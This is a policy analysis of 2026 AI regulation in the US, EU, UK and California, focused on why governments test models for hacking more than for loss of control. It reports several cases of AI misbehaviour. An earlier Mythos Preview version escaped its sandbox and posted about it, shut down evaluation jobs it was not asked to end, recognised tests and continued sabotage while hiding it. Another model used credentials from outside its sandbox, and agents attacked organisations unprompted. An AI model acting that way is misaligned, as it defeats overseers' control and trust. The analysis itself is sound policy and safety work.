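| Five Eyes guidance on agents, May 2026 | An organisation adopts agents | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as advice |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Mainly training compute | Yes | Yes | The Act does; signing the code is optional | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

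The US federal government watches hacking more closely than autonomy, and most official warnings also give hacking more attention. This is not true of the laws in the EU and California, which bind developers and name both dangers. The two measures in the table that mention only hacking impose no legal duty on developers.

Enforcement has so far focused on security more than the laws do. The American export controls of June 2026 removed models from public use because of security fears. By early December, four months after its powers over loss of control took effect, the Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation. If it opens one, the imbalance in enforcement will shrink.

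AISI tests models for self-replication and unwanted behaviour, but the results don't change a model's legal position in Britain. The US order attaches a consequence to a government test of hacking ability. European and Californian law relies mainly on training compute, which doesn't measure what a model is good at.

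## Why governments put cyber first, and what that leaves out

Under the US order of June 2026, new models qualify for federal review only on the basis of their hacking skill. The order gives no reason for leaving out other dangers. Officials have since given some reasons in speeches, and analysts have inferred others from the order's drafts, its timing and the agencies chosen to carry it out.

### What officials have said

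The order's opening section, printed in the Federal Register, lists as aims securing government and private computer systems against "external threats" and protecting American inventions from theft by adversaries. It also credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in an August speech that the administration wanted to get the technology to defenders as fast and as widely as possible. In September, he told another conference that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure" and keeping the technology from adversaries, according to CyberScoop.

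Cairncross also argued that regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. This is a case against detailed rules of any kind, so it doesn't explain why a voluntary review should cover only hacking. Hacking tests go out of date too. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench less than four months after researchers published results in which the best model scored about half. The order tells agencies to keep their hacking test up to date, and they could do the same for tests of other skills.

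Officials have given three reasons in public: helping defenders quickly, keeping AI from adversaries and sparing the industry. The other common explanations, which come mainly from analysts, are that cyber harm is nearer, that hacking is easier to test and that security agencies were already responsible for cyber threats.

### Helping defenders quickly

Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes the order as an attempt to create a "window of opportunity" for defenders (Ferren and Nguyen, *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*). They would get a powerful model early and use it to find flaws and distribute patches before adversaries have one as good.

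No such plan exists for making AI systems reliably obedient. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI's leaders told the British prime minister, in a letter dated 29 November, that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. A government that wants results this year can do more about software flaws than about AI obedience.

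But it may not be able to do as much as the order assumes. Ferren says that finding flaws is often easier than fixing them, and that many school districts and water plants struggle to install patches. By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported to them. The federal government has also cut its own cybersecurity workforce.

Developers can also act quickly against attacks that no one ordered. Within months of the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had cut its strongest models off from the live internet during training and built a system to halt them. These measures restrict the models without changing their inclinations, just as a software patch blocks an attack without changing the attacker's intentions. Governments prefer practical measures because they want to act quickly, but those measures need not all be about hacking.

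### How near the harm is

Nitansha Bansal of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, wrote that the administration was right to focus on cyber because its risks are "more immediate and directly relevant to national security". The comment appears in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), in which ten experts assess the order.

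The argument for putting cyber first was strong in June. Spies and criminals had already attacked real organisations with AI agents, while the known failures of control had done little damage. The attack on Hugging Face weakened the argument a month later. Officials finished the testing framework within weeks of that attack, but it still tested hacking ability, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House met companies only two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, which was perhaps too little time to redesign the framework. Officials had had longer to think by September, but Cairncross was still talking mainly about adversaries.

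British politicians reacted differently. On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the government in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after the Hugging Face attack. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions' computer systems in late November, Andy Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, although investigators had not finished their work. On the same day, he called for humans to keep control of AI.

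A government can therefore keep loss of control on its agenda after a cyberattack, but the attack does seem to affect which measures it can announce immediately. The domestic measures in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) are mostly about cyber. They include a review of every department's defences and a bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The announcement also mentions £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, without a breakdown.

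### How easily testers can verify success

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes the main argument for putting cyber first, which is that hacking ability can be tested fairly objectively because an attack either works or fails. It is much more contested whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

Dangerous behaviour can also be hard to test because it may be rare. If an agent misbehaves in a share r of its runs, and the runs are independent, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once is:

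n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

- An agent that completes a simulated attack 30% of the time needs 9 runs to show that it can.
- An agent that breaks into a real organisation once in 23,500 runs, the rate Anthropic found in its past tests, needs about 70,000.

Testers can find misbehavior sooner by designing scenarios that tempt the agent. Claude Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside its weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, so 7 runs would usually be enough to see it. A computer can check for this as easily as it checks a hacking exercise. But a regulator can't tell from the result how often the model would do the same in an office.

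A successful attack in a hacking test proves that a model has the skill, but a failed one may only mean that the testers used a poor scaffold or too small a token budget. Even when a test is objective, people can disagree about where to set the threshold, as OpenAI found when it had to judge whether Astra had attacked "many" hardened systems. Hacking is still easier to test than most other dangers, but the difference is smaller than Just Security implies.

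### Existing agencies and a familiar adversary

The NSA already employed people who understand hacking, which helps to explain why it decides which models the review covers. Expertise doesn't explain the rest of the arrangement well, because CAISI was already testing models for cyber and other national security risks. Instead of building on that work, the order creates a parallel track, which Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council warned may confuse companies about which agency to deal with.

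Trump also put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws and gave the main cyber agencies a consulting role. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, links that choice to concern about banks and to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's earlier dealings with AI companies. Ferren suggests the Treasury was simply one of the few departments with staff to spare. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to oversee the response to new cyber problems, but Lawfare doubts that it was leading the response to Mythos.

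A more important reason governments put cyber first is that hacking involves a human adversary. Officials have long experience of denying weapons to hostile states and prosecuting criminals. The Congressional Research Service compares the order's treatment of AI models to controls on lasers and sensors, which have both civilian and military uses. When an agent attacks without being told to, there is no hacker to prosecute or government to threaten.

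The administration does recognise control as a problem in the AI it uses itself. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. It directs agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. The order contains no equivalent requirement for the review of developers' new models.

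The review's design also fits poorly with a focus on adversaries. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council notes that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran operate outside the voluntary framework and can keep using open models. The early access may still help American defenders prepare for those states, but it gives officials no control over what those states build.

### The political cost

The order was signed after a public dispute over how far to regulate AI. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested that officials vet new models before release "just like an FDA drug" (the FDA is the US agency that approves medicines). Technology companies and some White House staff objected. Trump was due to sign a narrower order on 21 May but called off the signing, telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," as SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI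 executive order* (2026) reports.

CSIS compared the final text with a leaked draft and found them largely similar, but the government's early access had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Both versions were voluntary, according to Just Security. The late pressure from industry therefore shortened the review but did not narrow a broad measure to cyber.

Politics may have influenced the choice to focus on cyber at an earlier stage. Licensing, which would have covered advanced models in general, failed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy infers that the administration is governing AI through cybersecurity and national security instead of through a regulatory regime. A president who opposes regulating AI can present a hacking test as part of defending the country's networks. The resistance to broader regulation that mattered probably came from industry and within the administration, since CSIS cites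 polls in which most Americans want more federal regulation of AI.

### Why biological risk gets attention too

Biological weapons offer a way to check these explanations, because it is harder to test whether a model can help build one than whether it can hack. CAISI's 2025 instructions still name biosecurity alongside cybersecurity. In a guide to the US AI Action Plan, the Center for Health Security advises CAISI to rank biological risks by their possible outcomes, with pandemics at the top, and then develop tests for them. The Center sets priorities by how bad the harm could be and treats the difficulty of testing as a problem to solve.

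| Question | Hacking | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can testers easily verify success? | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Is there a human adversary? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Does the June 2026 order name it? | Yes | No | No |
| Do CAISI's 2025 instructions name it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the EU's Code of Practice name it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ease of testing could explain the June order, and the presence of an adversary could explain CAISI's instructions. Neither explains the European code, which covers all three dangers. With only three dangers to compare, either match could be a coincidence.

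A simpler explanation for the order is its timing. Anthropic announced a model that was exceptionally good at hacking, and eight weeks later Trump signed an order about hacking. If a model with alarming biological skills had come first, officials might have written a test for those skills, even if it was hard to design.

### The case for starting with cyber

Just Security supports the focus on cyber because a binding system would have to be built on a government test that can measure a dangerous ability. But it criticizes the administration for stopping at a voluntary review, which cannot bind a developer that is reckless, controlled by a foreign adversary or no longer cooperating.

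Kit Conklin of the Atlantic Council likes the order for nearly the opposite reason. Conklin thinks voluntary tests let the government learn about the most serious risks without slowing American companies in their competition with China. Conklin and Just Security agree about where to begin, but a move to mandatory testing, which Just Security would welcome, would lose Conklin's support.

Another argument for starting narrow is practical. Vinh Nguyen, Ferren's co-author, warns that defining covered models too broadly would overwhelm the few people able to evaluate them. Nguyen would still have the review cover autonomous operations and scientific reasoning as well as hacking, and examine both the model and the whole system around it.

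Supporters of the cyber focus can also reply that a long hacking test measures autonomy. To solve AISI's Zero Energy range, an agent had to work for hours without help, form plans, build tools and recover from failure. Those abilities would be useful in many other jobs. If hacking skill comes largely from general ability, a high cyber score is also a warning about many risks besides hacking. House Republicans' summary of the order describes the danger partly in terms of autonomy, citing a concern that models can carry out complex cyber operations "with minimal human input".

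The reply holds for capability but not for propensity, because the testers in Zero Energy told the agents to attack. An agent that attacks only when instructed could get the same score as one that would also attack to finish an ordinary task, such as filling in a spreadsheet. The reply also depends on the length of the test. A government that measured only exploit writing would learn little about whether an agent can keep working towards a goal for 15 hours. The American test is classified, so the public can't check what it measures.

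### What critics would add

The think tank IAPS welcomed the order but asked for wider coverage. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI* (Rosen and O'Brien), Theo Bearman calls the focus on cyber "understandable" but would also include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and the ability to speed up research autonomously. Otherwise, the government might not see other dangers until they had appeared.

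Joe O'Brien adds that companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and may never release some of them. A company might keep a model private because public access would be too risky, or because it wants to use the model to speed up its own AI research. O'Brien wants the NSA to test such models whatever the company's plans for them.

Testing more subjects would require more testers, and IAPS doubts that the government has enough even now. Bearman proposes giving qualified outside evaluators access, but notes that evaluators working with AI companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models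 meet it. Outside checks would catch some errors in the cyber test but would not extend testing to other subjects.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* (2026), Jennifer Tang writes that benchmarks may miss failures that appear only when a model interacts with other systems and tools. The booking assistant in Australia is a small example, since the trouble came from what it could access and what its owner wanted. Tech Policy Press objects that privacy, civil liberties and public safety are also left out. Those concerns go beyond both threat models, because a government could violate people's privacy with an AI system that works as intended.

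Officials might already be testing for more than hacking. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the government has some discretion to widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

### Mythos Preview as a warning about control

Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the order, can also support the broader threat model. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026), by two researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that policymakers should have read Mythos Preview as a warning about loss of control, not only about misuse. They wrote it in April, more than two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

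Most of their evidence comes from Anthropic's own report on the model. An earlier version escaped from a restricted environment and then posted an account of the escape on public websites. When someone asked the model to end one evaluation job, it shut down others as well. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere.

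In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview did not begin sabotage on its own when given research tasks. But when AISI started it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued twice as often as its predecessors, usually while hiding what it was doing. The second test measures behavior after something has already gone wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic called the final model "greatly improved". It rated the risk of serious harm from the model's own misbehaviour as very low, though higher than for previous models. The evidence therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview was close to escaping human control. Still, the model gave officials reasons to worry about both hacking and loss of control, and the order they wrote covered only hacking.

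Besides changing what is tested, Verma and Tkeshelashvili would rely less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. They point out that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of the model, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, while staff were using it under monitoring. The July attack supports their view, since OpenAI's agents spent days inside another company's systems before OpenAI noticed.

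### Old weaknesses and new flaws

Another objection concerns priorities within cybersecurity. According to Nextgov's *AI advances are pushing governments to treat cyberattacks as routine*, Jonathon Ellison, the NCSC's director for national resilience, told a conference in August that policy discussions can focus too much on AI discovering new vulnerabilities. For many organisations, the known weaknesses left by years of underinvestment are a more immediate problem.

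The record of attacks supports Ellison's view. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen logins, and Ferren expects ransomware gangs to keep buying logins where that costs less than developing AI-written exploits. Testing whether a model can find a zero-day in a well-defended browser reveals little about the risk to a hospital running software that nobody has updated for years.

But AI also makes it easier for hackers to find weaknesses in older technology, Joseph Alm of the US Department of Homeland Security told the same conference. A model far below the threshold for a federal review might be capable enough to help them. Rajiv Gupta, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, warned that governments will not have a "patch army" to fix every system. Canada is instead planning how to preserve essential services in a severe disruption, including a hypothetical three months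 without the internet.

Ellison's objection supports spending money on securing old systems, whatever officials decide about testing new models. This would help against both threats, because an outdated server is as vulnerable to a criminal's agent as to one that attacks without instructions.

### One trigger applied to four models

The choice of test matters most when it changes which models officials see. A government using a trigger like the one in the June order would review a model only if it reached a threshold for hacking skill, its developer planned to release it to outside partners, and the developer agreed to take part. The real threshold is secret, so some of the answers below are judgements.

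| Model | Reaches the cyber threshold? | Planned release to partners? | Developer takes part? | Reviewed? | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Almost certainly | Yes | Probably | Yes | The existing trigger |
| An internal model that its developer never plans to release | Probably | No | Nothing prompts it to | No | A cyber test at first internal use, with tests of behaviour and containment |
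| A foreign open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 | Depends on the threshold | No, it goes straight to the public | No | No | A cyber test as soon as outsiders can use it |
| A model strong in AI research but weak in hacking | No | Yes | Yes | No | A test of AI research ability |

The trigger suits Mythos Preview best. Anthropic announced the model and its release to partners on 7 April, so a 30-day review could have begun on 8 March. Officials would have learned about its hacking skill in time to warn software makers. They would have learned less about control, because earlier versions had produced nearly all the severe incidents and the trigger involves no test of behaviour.

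The test would work on an internal model, such as the one behind most of the July attack, but nobody would run it. Officials could fix this by moving the test to when a company's own staff or agents first use a model. They would also need to test how the model behaves when it cannot finish a task by permitted means, and whether it can escape the environment where the company runs it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency wants broad access, but a company can refuse under a voluntary framework.

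For foreign open-weight models, testing without the developer's help matters more than a new kind of test. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its announcement. They could not have stopped its release, so the result is mainly useful for telling defenders to patch faster. A threshold set at the level of Mythos Preview would have missed Kimi K3, which was much weaker at writing exploits. American open models would also fall outside the review, and Cairncross says the administration wants to encourage more of them.

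The last model is partly hypothetical. Claude Opus 5 comes closest. Anthropic judged it comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research, but it produced far fewer working exploits. A cyber test cannot identify such a model at any threshold useful for finding models that are dangerous at hacking. Officials would have to give it research tasks, such as designing and running experiments to improve another model, and compare its results with those of human researchers.

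A model that is poor at hacking but good at AI research could still help build models that are better at hacking. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models' cyber time horizon grows fourfold in 9.4 months. If the research model doubled the pace of progress, a figure I made up for illustration, the time horizon would grow sixteenfold in the same period. The developer could begin that research as soon as training ended, so a test 30 days before release would come too late.
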